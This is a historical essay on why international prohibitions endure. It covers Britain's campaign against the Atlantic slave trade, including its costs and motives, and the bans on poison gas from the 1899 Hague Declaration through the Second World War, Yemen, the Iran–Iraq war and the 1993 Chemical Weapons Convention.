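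Gwee and Tan conclude that the patrols had at best a modest effect on the trade and that Brazil's law was decisive, though British pressure helped bring it about. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. These judgements are compatible if British coercion worked mainly by changing Brazil's policy. The Royal Navy could burn a ship in harbour, but it could not police a long foreign coast or arrest the merchants who financed the voyages. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberal states should use force sparingly and look harder for alternatives.

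Suppressing the trade to Cuba took longer because the United States obstructed it. Spain, which ruled the island, had agreed in 1817 to end the trade, but slave ships kept arriving into the 1860s. In 1840 Britain sent an abolitionist to Havana as consul-general to press the authorities to register slaves, so that officials could identify and free new arrivals. After a slave revolt in 1844, an 1845 law instead forbade searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves. The British navy began to act in Cuban waters in 1858, but Britain withdrew it for fear that the United States would seize the island. The United States agreed in 1862 that the two countries could search each other's ships, during the Civil War, when the slave states had left Congress. Cuba banned further imports in 1867, and the last known slave voyage across the Atlantic ended that year.

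| Country | Agreed in principle | Effective change | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1808 | 1862, accepted mutual search | Civil War |
| France | 1815 | 1848, freed its colonial slaves | revolution at home |
| Portugal | 1817 | 1842, accepted an effective treaty | British searches without consent |
| Spain (Cuba) | 1817 | 1867, banned further imports | British pressure and the American change of policy |
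| Brazil | 1826 | 1850, enforced a ban | British attacks in its ports |

These delays lasted between 24 and 54 years. Britain had the dominant navy of the age, but it could enforce a common rule only on weak states. It used force against Portugal and Brazil, which could do little in return. It backed down in disputes with France and the United States, and both changed course mainly for domestic reasons.

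### Rivals and slave-grown sugar

For most of the campaign, Britain's competitors profited from its restraint. American, French and Spanish merchants took over much of Britain's slave trade on the African coast. Cuba had depended on foreigners, including the British, for its captives. *Foundation and Growth of the Cuban-Based Transatlantic Slave Trade, 1790-1820* (González, 2019) describes how the island built its own slave-trading business in those years. Cuba's slave population grew from 39,000 in the 1780s to 400,000 in the 1860s, according to the Tracing Center's *Cuba and the Slave Trade*.

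British planters could no longer buy enslaved people from Africa, while their competitors could. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in rival slave economies. Britain's share of world sugar output dropped from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850. The planters, who had fought abolition, now wanted Britain to suppress the foreign trade aggressively because they bore costs that their competitors escaped. By then, however, they had little political influence.

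High import duties on foreign sugar gave the planters some protection and kept much slave-grown sugar out of the British market. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the duties cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. When a Whig government tried to remove this protection in 1841, abolitionists objected that cheaper imports would increase the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil. Thirty-three of the government's own members of Parliament deserted it, and the government fell.

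Free traders won five years later, when the Sugar Duties Act of 1846 began to equalise the duties and opened the British market to slave-grown sugar. Production and the demand for slaves rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s more than 78,000 captives a year were leaving West Africa, on Kaufmann and Pape's figures. Britain was now paying its navy to stop the slave trade while British shoppers helped to finance it by buying the sugar. The public had been willing to bear some of the cost of abolition, but it would not keep paying more for an everyday food.

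Yet the campaign continued. In 1850 William Hutt, who had chaired a parliamentary inquiry into its effectiveness, moved to end the patrols, and Parliament rejected the motion. Competition had weakened one of the policies that supported the ban, but Britain did not return to the trade.

### How much the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost British society about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. This often-repeated figure is less reliable than it seems.

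| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Lost slave trade, including supplies for slavers | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
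| Total given by Kaufmann and Pape | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the 0.17% for exports to West Africa, so the total may leave that row out, perhaps because it overlaps with the supplies sold to slavers. Kaufmann and Pape do not explain the difference or show how they calculated the individual rows.

Two rows of the table can be checked against other numbers in their article. They put Britain's national debt at £800 million, or about 225% of national income, which implies an income of about £356 million. The £20 million that Parliament granted to slave owners in 1833 was 5.6% of that, or 0.09% a year when spread over sixty years, as in the table. The same method gives 0.26% to 0.28% for the extra cost of sugar between 1835 and 1846. This is slightly above the table's figure, as expected, because national income was growing.

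The larger rows are much harder to verify. Lost trade and shipping make up about three quarters of the total. This figure assumes Britain would have kept that business, and the loss to the country also depends on what else the ships, money and workers could have done. A merchant who stopped sending goods to slavers could sell something elsewhere, perhaps at a lower profit. The compensation and part of the higher sugar price went to planters, many of whom lived in England, so some of the cost to taxpayers and consumers was income for other people in Britain.

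The 1.8% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the whole country's loss. Public spending on enforcement and compensation was 0.14% of national income, less than the 0.23% that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Still, Britain clearly lost money, and many of its citizens knew in advance that it would. In 1789, for example, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

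The campaign also killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease, and caused war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853. By Gwee and Tan's count, more than 14% of the navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrols at the campaign's height, around 1850.

### Why Britain persisted

In 1805, shortly before Parliament banned the slave trade, the West Indies supplied a growing share of a growing market, and trade with them was worth more than all of Britain's other trade within its empire. Eltis's evidence on slave prices also suggests that the slave trade was not in decline when it ended. These findings count against the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. If Williams was right, the slave trade would be a poor test of whether prohibitions can last when breaking them is profitable.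 The planters' reliable supporters in the House of Commons did fall later, from at least 35 in the mid-1820s to fewer than 20 in 1833, which made it easier to free the slaves. But the planters grew weaker after the ban, and partly because of it, so their decline cannot explain why Parliament passed it.

The historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's decision to act against its own economic interest "econocide". The evidence on trade supports him. Howard Temperley, in a review quoted on The Victorian Web, goes further and suggests that Britain could have dominated the slave trade and outproduced Cuba and Brazil. But this doesn't explain why the government chose abolition despite the expense.

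Kaufmann and Pape trace Britain's suppression of the slave trade to domestic religious politics. Most Britons had long thought slavery immoral without doing anything about it. In the 1780s, Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) and evangelicals inside the Church began to campaign together against the trade. Many of them believed that God would punish the nation for its sins, and saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocratic rule and religious discrimination they faced at home. These beliefs made the material cost seem unimportant.

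Committed abolitionists never had a majority in Parliament, and around 1800 they could count on only about thirty members of the Commons. They succeeded when larger parties had reasons to accommodate them. In 1792 the Commons voted for abolition after 390,000 people had signed petitions, but the House of Lords shelved the bill. Fear of the French Revolution then made conservatives hostile to all reform. By 1807 that fear had eased, a new government favoured abolition, and conservatives could improve their reputation by conceding it without changing how Britain was governed.

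After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters. Between 1835 and 1857 the gap between the two main parties never exceeded 16% of the vote, so neither could safely offend them. Their electoral influence helps more to explain why the campaign continued than why it began, since few Dissenters had any political power in 1807. Gwee and Tan's study of parliamentary votes on ending the patrols gives some independent support. They found that ideology explained these votes better than anything else, but their result does not show whether members followed their own convictions or their voters'.

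The historian Christopher Brown emphasises national reputation. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with Asterisk, he describes a gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it. He argues that the loss of the American colonies helped close this gap by making opposition to slavery a way for Britons to restore their country's moral standing. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, gives an example from 1807, when Parliament knew that the US Congress was likely to end slave imports the following year and did not want to leave the moral credit to the Americans. Reputation also helped keep the patrols going, since their defenders argued in 1850 that giving up would damage British prestige. This motive is hard to separate from the religious one, because many Britons saw the loss of America as God's punishment.

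Naval dominance made it easier for Britain to ban the slave trade. Defenders of the trade had argued that it supported British sea power, but the historian Petley finds that the revolution in Haiti and the victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had helped to weaken this argument by 1807. With the French and Spanish fleets destroyed, Britain could give up some colonial wealth without fearing invasion. Its navy also allowed it to coerce Brazil, which a smaller country with the same convictions could not have done. But naval strength doesn't explain why Britain wanted the ban, because Britain could have used the same fleet to protect its own slavers.

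Religious politics and reputation together best explain Britain's motives, and naval power explains much of what it managed to impose on other countries. Kaufmann and Pape add that the lack of foreign help may have strengthened Britain's resolve, because countries that share a burden each ask whether they are contributing too much, while a country acting alone can take pride in setting an example. But they chose this case because it was the most expensive moral campaign they could find, and they acknowledge that a theory built on it needs testing on other cases.

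### The general pattern of prohibition

*Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990) compares the bans on slavery and the slave trade with those on piracy, counterfeiting, drug trafficking and aircraft hijacking. Nadelmann defines a global prohibition regime as a set of norms that forbid an activity in both international law and the criminal law of individual states. These norms apply to private people and companies as well as governments.

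He describes a typical sequence. At first most societies regard the activity as legitimate. Campaigners then redefine it as an evil, and some governments press others to outlaw it through diplomacy, economic inducements or force. If they succeed, most states make it a crime and cooperate against it. In the final stage it survives only on a small scale in obscure places. Many bans never reach that stage. Drug trafficking, for instance, is illegal almost everywhere but persists because demand is strong and drugs are easy to hide.

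The slave trade fits this sequence well, though more than forty years passed between the first national bans and effective enforcement. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the treaties against the trade as one of the first international treaty regimes, backed by military force if necessary. The trade was also fairly easy to detect. A slaver needed a large ship, special equipment and a voyage that averaged about two months, and most captives left Africa from a small number of ports. After the voyage, planters had to keep their new workers where local officials could find them, but the trade continued because those officials did not want to look.

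Nadelmann, quoted in a blog post of reading notes, *Nadelman* (2008), accepts that such bans tend to reflect the economic and political interests of the dominant states, but insists that religious belief, compassion, fear and prejudice matter too. Kaufmann and Pape dispute his further claim that these campaigns draw their power from a belief in universal human community that crosses borders. They find that British abolitionists gained almost nothing from foreign allies and that their links with France harmed them during the French Revolution. In France, British pressure made abolitionists look unpatriotic. On this evidence, foreign campaigners may do less to make a powerful state adopt a prohibition than voters whose support its leaders need.

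### Ending the trade and ending slavery

The United States banned the Atlantic slave trade but kept slavery for more than half a century afterward. It had received only about 5% of the Africans who reached the Americas, and its cotton planters relied on the growth of the existing slave population and on a domestic slave trade. They lost little by giving up imports, so their compliance is weak evidence that a ban can last when breaking it is profitable.

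Britain ended slavery in most of its empire with the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, which began freeing more than 800,000 people. Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could legitimately own a person, but a Parliament of property owners would not set a precedent for taking property without compensation. Marginal Revolution defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to get the owners to accept the law. The owners also received several more years of compulsory labour, called apprenticeship, until more petitions and public meetings ended it in 1838.

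American slave owners were far richer and more powerful than the West Indian planters. Ending slavery nationwide required a constitutional amendment, which the slave states could block, and it took a civil war to overcome them. Slavery remained legal in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888, decades after both had stopped importing people from Africa.

The League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926 turned these national decisions into a general rule. It defined slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any of the powers of ownership. Its parties promised to suppress the slave trade and to abolish slavery "progressively and as soon as possible". They still allowed governments to use forced labour for public purposes, with some restrictions. Within twenty years, Nazi Germany had forced millions of foreign civilians and prisoners to work for it, and the Soviet Union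 had built a vast system of labour camps.

Forced labour still exists. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. States imposed it on 3.9 million of them, and private employers, traffickers and others on the rest. Forced labour is a broader category than legal slavery and covers anyone who works involuntarily under threat of a penalty.

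The Atlantic slave trade has ended, but slavery itself has been abolished only in law. No state's law still recognises a right to own a person, so anyone who holds people by force has to conceal it or call it something else. Governments that compel people to work usually present it as punishment, public service or training. A ban on the legal status of slavery is easier to maintain than a ban on the exploitation, because a government can give up the status without losing the labour.

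## Why poison gas was banned, used and then withheld, from 1899 to 1945

States that gave up poison gas risked losing a war, because an enemy might use it to break through their lines. Britain did not face that risk when it gave up the slave trade. Between 1899 and 1945 the great powers banned gas, used it on a large scale and banned it again. They then mostly kept it off the battlefield in the Second World War, although they observed few other limits.

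### A ban on projectiles

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments adopted the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, promising not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only to wars between the parties, and it lapsed if an outside state joined the fighting. The United States did not join the declaration. Britain joined in 1907, as letters published by the UK Foreign Office (1907) show.

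On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released 170 tons of chlorine on French, Algerian and Canadian soldiers, according to The Herald. They let the wind carry the gas from canisters. Mattox reports in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* that Germany denied any violation, arguing that a canister is not a projectile. That argument fitted the wording of the declaration, but separate Hague rules, ratified by all the major powers, forbade all poison and poisoned weapons.

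Erich von Falkenhayn, who headed the German general staff, argued that ordinary weapons often failed completely against trenches and that gas would not overtax German industry. The German officer Rudolf Binding predicted in his diary that the world would "rage about it at first and then imitate us". Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, promptly obtained the cabinet's permission to retaliate with gas, and British troops released chlorine at Loos that September. General Charles Ferguson, a British corps commander, called gas cowardly but thought Britain had to copy the enemy to win.

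Both sides moved on to phosgene and then, in 1917, to mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lingers on the ground. By the end of the war, a quarter of all artillery shells contained chemicals, according to von Hippel (2022). Mattox puts the number of gas casualties at about 1.29 million, of whom 93% survived, which implies about 90,000 deaths. Gas did not break the stalemate for either side, and both had to fight under worse conditions than if neither had used it.

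### A promise not to strike first

After the war the Allies forbade Germany to make or possess chemical weapons but kept their own, and their officers opposed applying the same rule to every country. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how military advisers to the League of Nations concluded in 1920 that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Many of the chemicals also had ordinary industrial uses. Experts at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 largely agreed, and thought the only practical limit was one protecting cities and other large groups of civilians.

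The American delegation disagreed and, with public support, persuaded the other powers to accept a complete ban on use. But the treaty containing the ban also restricted submarines, and it never took effect because France objected to the submarine clauses. No general treaty replaced the 1899 declaration until 1925. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) notes that British forces used a new gas weapon, the M-device, against Bolshevik troops in 1919.

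In 1925 a Geneva conference on the arms trade revived the Washington ban and extended it to germ warfare. The resulting Geneva Protocol entered into force in 1928.

| Agreement | What it forbade | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration, 1899 | projectiles whose sole object was to spread harmful gas | its parties, in wars among themselves |
| Hague rules on land war, 1899 and 1907 | poison and poisoned weapons | all the major powers |
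| Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | making, importing or possessing chemical weapons | Germany |
| Washington treaty, 1922 | using gas in war | nobody, because it never took effect |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | using gas or bacteriological methods in war | its parties, in relation to one another |

The Protocol left states free to develop, produce and stockpile gas. Zanders explains that it worked as a contract, so a party that suffered a gas attack could reply with gas. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they joined, saying they would be bound only towards other parties, and no longer towards an enemy that broke the rule or whose allies did. The Protocol set no penalties and gave no protection to colonies or insurgents. NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, describes the result as a no-first-use agreement with voluntary compliance and no means of verification.

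It did permit reciprocity, in which each side keeps a limit as long as its rival does and answers a breach in kind. The stockpiles made a sudden breach possible, but they also let the enemy respond almost as fast, so the side that used gas first was unlikely to hold an advantage for long.

### Ethiopia and China

The historian Richard Overy recounts in a EuropeNow book review, *Holding Their Breath* (2024), that Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1936 and Japan used it in China. Italy and Ethiopia had both accepted the Protocol, so Italy's attacks clearly breached it. Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. The League had imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion itself, but it lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

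In a message held in U.S. State Department records, the Chinese government reported that Japan had used mustard gas at Ichang in October 1941 and that Chinese and foreign doctors had examined the injured soldiers. It warned of further large-scale use unless other countries denounced the attacks. Roosevelt (1942), in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, cited "authoritative reports" of Japanese gas attacks and threatened retaliation "in kind and in full measure" if they continued.

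The United States never carried out its threat to retaliate. Overy agrees with the book he reviews that retaliating required solid knowledge that the enemy had adopted gas as an approved tactic, and the Allies had no hard evidence of this in China. Gas is hard to hide from the people it injures, but distant governments still lacked proof they were willing to act on. They also had a reason not to look hard for proof, because finding it would have obliged them to start a gas war on China's behalf.

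These breaches did not spread to wars between the great powers, probably because Italy and Japan had risked little by using gas against Ethiopia and China, which could not retaliate in kind. Japan was more careful with the United States, which had a large arsenal. In February 1944 the pope's representative in Washington passed on Japan's assurance that it would not use gas if the United States did not use it either (U.S. State Department, *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas*). The unanswered breaches had eroded the protection the rule gave weak countries, but a great power that attacked another with gas still had to expect gas in return.

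### Fear of retaliation

Gas was hardly used on European battlefields in the Second World War, which is harder to explain. Both sides had expected gas attacks, and the British government had given gas masks to its whole population.

The Allies made their threats public. In May 1942 Churchill promised to treat a German gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on Britain, and to reply "on the largest possible scale". On 8 June 1943 Roosevelt pledged that the United States would never use gas first and promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" if the Axis used it against any of the Allies (Moon, *Pressing at the Limits*). The Royal Air Force drew up lists of German cities to attack with gas if Germany used it first.

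The best evidence that such threats worked comes from the German side. In 1936 a German chemist looking for insecticides discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, which kills in tiny amounts through the lungs or skin. The Allies did not know it existed. According to von Hippel, Hitler met Otto Ambros, a chemist who had organised its production, and the armaments minister Albert Speer in May 1943 to discuss gas attacks on Soviet forces. Ambros warned that the Allies could make more gas than Germany. Hitler replied that only Germany had tabun. Ambros told him, wrongly, that the Allies also knew of it and could outproduce Germany in nerve agents.

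American scientific journals had stopped publishing on chemicals related to nerve agents, which may have misled Ambros into thinking the Allies had such weapons. American censors were protecting research on the insecticide DDT. Fear of retaliation restrained Germany, but its fear of retaliation with nerve agents was mistaken. Better intelligence about the Allies would have weakened the rule against using gas.

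Reciprocity could also have failed by accident. In December 1943 German bombers hit the Italian port of Bari and blew up an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas injured at least 617 servicemen, 83 of whom died. The Allies, who had brought the bombs so that they could retaliate against a gas attack, censored the news. When it leaked, they announced that they would not use gas unless the enemy did so first. Without that announcement, Germany might have thought the Allies were preparing to strike first and used gas before they could.

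Fear of retaliation explains less about Britain's restraint in 1944. On 6 July Churchill asked his military staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas, mainly mustard, would benefit Britain. He wanted to help the armies in Normandy and was prepared to attack German cities if rockets did serious damage to London. He estimated that Britain could drop 20 tons of gas for every ton that Germany dropped.

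The staff listed some 60 cities as possible targets but advised against the plan. They did not believe gas would have a decisive effect on the result or length of the war. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

In the letter *Churchill and Gas*, Lewis (2013) points out that the staff paper gave only military arguments. Lewis, a British member of Parliament who has written a book on British military planning in the 1940s, concludes that mutual deterrence kept gas off the battlefield and that the Protocol had virtually no effect. But Churchill had told the staff that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic" and asked for a study by people who were not "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", so the lack of moral argument in their answer is weak evidence of what they thought.

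The Pacific war is the hardest case for deterrence theory to explain. The American gas stockpile reached 146,000 tons, about twenty times Japan's, according to American Heritage (1985), and the United States had not ratified the Protocol. The historian Bernstein notes in *Poison Gas* that by 1945 Generals George Marshall and Douglas MacArthur wanted to use gas against Japanese forces, but the United States had not done so when Japan surrendered in August. Neither the law nor fear of Japanese gas seems enough to explain this restraint, although Japan surrendered before the planned invasion, when the temptation to use gas would have been strongest.

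### Arsenals, armies and leaders

Poor preparation explains some of the early restraint in the Second World War, but not why the restraint outlasted the shortages. Britain had too little gas in 1940, and Churchill complained constantly about slow production. American preparations still lagged behind requirements in the summer of 1944. By that year, however, Britain had more than 700,000 gas bombs and spray tanks and almost 4.5 million chemical shells and mines. By the end of the war the two sides had built up half a million tons of gas, five times what armies had used in the First World War.

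Gas also suited trenches better than fast-moving armies. *Poison Gas in War*, a wartime article in The New Republic, pointed out that mustard gas would have slowed the Germans if they had used it on ground they meant to cross. This fits Germany's victories up to 1941, but not the defense of a beach, where an army wants to make the ground impassable. Churchill called the Normandy beaches the greatest temptation that Germany had ever faced. The argument also doesn't apply to the bombing of cities, where no troops were following. German experts left gas out of the V-weapons fired at England because they thought it would add little to the destruction and terror the explosives already caused.

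In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that a military's culture, its settled beliefs about how to fight, determines which weapons it wants to use. Officers who saw no place for gas in their way of fighting neglected it and advised against it, regardless of the law or the enemy's weapons. He contrasts gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, where restraint broke down.

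Much of the British evidence supports Legro. In June 1940, after the retreat from Dunkirk, the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed spraying gas on any German troops who landed in England, whether or not they had used it first. The director of home defence objected that Britain would gain only a minor surprise, lose the "moral advantage of keeping our pledges" and invite retaliation on a crowded island. Dill's chief of staff wrote that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won.

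Still, the proposal came from the army's most senior officer, and Marshall and MacArthur later wanted gas too. The Wilson Quarterly's *Seeking Victory on the Western Front*, a review of a book by Albert Palazzo, describes how the British army had made gas a methodical part of its doctrine and training by 1918. If later officers did not want gas, the army's culture had changed, and the prohibition may have been part of the reason.

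Churchill backed Dill within weeks, and the air force prepared squadrons to carry out the plan. By late September Churchill had apparently changed his mind. The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes a minute in which he ruled that "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". Germany didn't invade, so Britain never had to choose between keeping its promise and using a weapon it thought might save it.

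The leaders' personal feelings explain even less. Churchill had no aversion to gas. Roosevelt condemned it in public, and his pledge committed the American government, but he died in April 1945, four months before the Pacific war ended. Hitler had been temporarily blinded by mustard gas in 1918, which may have made him reluctant at first. But by 1943 he was arguing for tabun with his chemist.

### Gas in the camps

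While Germany withheld gas from the battlefield, it used gas to murder millions of people, most of them Jews. Camp staff used Zyklon B, a pesticide that releases hydrogen cyanide, and other units used carbon monoxide in vans.

In September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a small group in Washington, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten Germany with gas unless these killings stopped. It cited the public promises to retaliate for gas attacks on civilians. The Joint Chiefs' advisers drafted a refusal, arguing that Germany would continue the murders and that unrestricted gas warfare would follow. The Joint Chiefs sent a shorter reply, saying that from a military point of view the matter was outside their competence.

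Moon concludes that the threats covered only members of the Allied coalition, and the Jews of occupied Europe had no government in it. The Protocol had a similar limit. It prohibited the use of gas "in war" between its parties, and the victims of the camps were prisoners. The restraint historians try to explain therefore applied between armed forces that could hurt each other, and did not express a general refusal to kill people with gas. Lewis writes more bluntly that the Nazis gassed the Jews because their victims could not hit back.

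### Was gas a taboo?

The best-known argument that norms mattered comes from the political scientist Richard Price. Price (1995), in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, asks why chemical weapons, out of countless new weapons, became a mark of "uncivilized" conduct. He developed the answer in a book two years later. The argument has five main steps:

1. Gas is not uniquely cruel. Explosives and fire also cause terrible injuries, so the nature of the weapon cannot explain why people condemn this one above others.
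2. The ban began partly by chance. Governments renounced gas shells in 1899, before anyone had shown that they worked, and later diplomats built on that text because it was there.
3. Once the ban existed, it changed what leaders had to justify. They could order high explosives as a matter of routine, but using gas was a grave step.
4. The ban was bound up with power. States that called themselves civilised owed each other restraint and felt freer to use gas on people they considered beneath them.
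5. Fear of retaliation is therefore an incomplete explanation, because it takes for granted that both sides already saw gas as a separate kind of weapon, with its own threshold.

Churchill's minute supports the third step more than he intended. He called moral objections to gas a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts, but he also wrote that he would use it only if it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. He did not hold conventional bombs to that standard. Overy raises a related problem for the theory of deterrence. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities although each knew that the other would reply, so the prospect of retaliation alone cannot explain why they treated gas differently. The use of gas in the camps, in Ethiopia and in China fits the fourth step, as does a 1919 memorandum in which Churchill favoured gas against "uncivilised tribes",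 though he added that it need not be the deadliest kind.

"Taboo" is still too strong a word for the 1940s. In *Holding Their Breath*, the book Overy reviews, Dorsey examines how close Britain, the United States and Canada came to using gas. She finds that experts and ordinary people spent much time considering its use and did not regard it as obsolete or taboo. The documents support her, since Dill, Churchill, Hitler and Marshall all treated gas as a real option. After the bloody battle for the island of Tarawa in 1943, Americans argued in newspapers about using gas, although Time's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* reported that people were still horrified by its use in the previous war.

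The norm against gas was strong enough to make first use an exceptional decision, which people had to defend to colleagues, allies and the public. This gave opponents several chances to stop a proposal. Churchill, for instance, expected to have to win over both Stalin and Roosevelt. But people could still argue for first use, and Overy thinks the Allies might well have used gas if they had believed it necessary.

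### Whether gas was worth using

In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, an essay on his blog ACOUP, the military historian Bret Devereaux argues that modern armies gave up gas because it served them poorly, and that their restraint needs no moral explanation. Soldiers can protect themselves from gas far more cheaply than from explosives. He estimates that a modern mask and suit cost about $500 per person, whereas nobody can carry armour that stops a one-ton bomb. An attacker also needs huge quantities of gas, which are difficult to store and deliver. Finally, gas hinders armies that win by moving quickly, because they have to cross the ground they have contaminated.

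On this view, gas remains useful mainly to weak armies that fight other weak armies in sieges and trenches, or terrorise unprotected civilians. Devereaux doubts that fear of escalation restrained anyone in a war that the participants already saw as a fight for survival. He argues that any of them would have used gas if they had thought it would win the war. He also observes that major military powers have destroyed most or all of their chemical weapons while refusing to join the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, which they still expect to need. He concludes that states succeed in banning a weapon only once it is of little use to the great powers.

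If he is right, gas is a poor test of whether a prohibition can last, because the parties gave up little by keeping it. Gas's low military value certainly helped the prohibition last. It was a large part of the British staff's case against using gas in 1944, and it meant that the gain from a breach was usually small compared with the damage from retaliation.

But Devereaux explains the average case better than the exceptions. Leaders act on what they expect a weapon to do, and several expected a great deal from gas. Dill thought it would do more than high explosives to troops crowded on a beach. General Hermann Ochsner, who supervised chemical weapons for the German army, had no doubt that gas would throw London into unbearable turmoil. MacArthur and Marshall faced defenders dug in on islands, much like the static armies Devereaux thinks gas can work against.

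How useful a weapon is also depends partly on the rule against it. Gas is less useful to a country that has to explain it to allies, train reluctant officers and prepare for retaliation in kind, and Devereaux himself lists lost diplomatic support and damage to morale among its drawbacks. A prohibition that adds such drawbacks can stop a country from using a moderately useful weapon. It would have much less effect if the country expected the weapon to bring victory before the enemy could retaliate. Hitler may have believed in May 1943 that tabun was such a weapon, but Ambros dissuaded him by falsely reporting that the Allies had it too.

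## How the chemical weapons ban survived violations after 1945

The great powers kept their stocks of poison gas after the Second World War, and until the 1990s the main rule against using it was still the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Egypt and Iraq both used gas against enemies who had little or none of their own, and other governments did almost nothing in response.

### Yemen, Iran and Halabja

Egypt sent troops to Yemen in 1962 to help a new republican government fight royalist tribes. NTI's *Egypt Chemical Overview* finds strong evidence that the troops used bombs and shells filled with phosgene and mustard. In the worst attack on NTI's list of reported incidents, 27 bombs killed 140 people at Kitaf in January 1967. Egypt denied using gas. According to the Weatherhead Center's *Forgotten Gas Attacks in Yemen Haunt Syria Crisis*, the Soviet Union protected its ally from condemnation in the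 UN Security Council, and the Red Cross received only a shipment of gas masks when it appealed to the UN for a response.

Diplomatic Courier's *The Tenuous Taboo* goes too far in concluding that this silence exposed the taboo on gas as false. Egypt did not use gas against Israel when the two went to war in June 1967, only weeks after it had gassed Yemeni villages. As in Ethiopia and China, the rule had failed people who could not retaliate.

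Iraq did more damage to the rule because it gained more from breaking it. It first used gas against Iranian troops in 1983, and the Wilson Center quotes an Iraqi press release from February 1984 that called the invaders insects and promised an "annihilation insecticide". A month later, UN specialists confirmed that Iran had been hit with chemical bombs. The Security Council responded with a note from its president, according to an Iranian account published by Iran Watch (2002).

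On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing as many as 5,000 people. American officials suggested that Iran had used gas there too. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* says they may have done so because Washington wanted an arms embargo against Iran and had little chance of getting one while Iran was plainly the victim.

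The Security Council waited nearly eight weeks before adopting *Resolution 612 (1988)*, which expressed dismay that the use of gas had become more intensive but named no offender. The Council told both sides to refrain from using gas and asked other states to control exports to both, as *Iran-Iraq conflict; chemical weapons use condemned in Security Council* records. In July, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, acknowledged at a press conference that his country was using chemical weapons. The Council adopted a stronger resolution only in late August, after the ceasefire. That resolution, reproduced by the ICRC, condemned the use of gas "resolutely" and encouraged prompt UN investigations.

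Aziz also claimed that Iran had started it, so he was still claiming an exception to the rule rather than denying that it existed. But he could publicly admit the act and expect no penalty. Armies have used chemical weapons in more than a dozen conflicts, usually without decisive results. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (2024) argues that this war was different because gas arguably helped Iraq regain the upper hand and forced Iran to accept a ceasefire, which would mean that Iraq benefited from breaking the rule and faced almost no penalty.

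The weak response to Iraq's chemical attacks damaged the existing rule, but it also showed what a stronger one would need. *Silent World Fuels Growth of Chemical Arsenals*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, warned in August 1988 that other governments would seek chemical weapons too, and some did. The war also embarrassed the countries whose firms had supplied Iraq, which had faced no obstacles to its purchases before 1984. In 1985 a group of mostly Western governments, the Australia Group, began to coordinate their controls on chemical exports. Talks in Geneva on a complete ban, which had gone on for years, became more urgent.

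### What the 1993 Convention changed

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997.

| | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | use in war | use, development, production, possession and transfer |
| Retaliation with gas | allowed under many states' reservations | never allowed |
| Checks | none | declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections |
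| States that stay out | no penalty | limits on their trade in listed chemicals |
| Permanent body | none | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague |

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, attributes the Convention's greater reach to the OPCW's intrusive verification powers. The treaty banning biological weapons, by comparison, has no inspectors.

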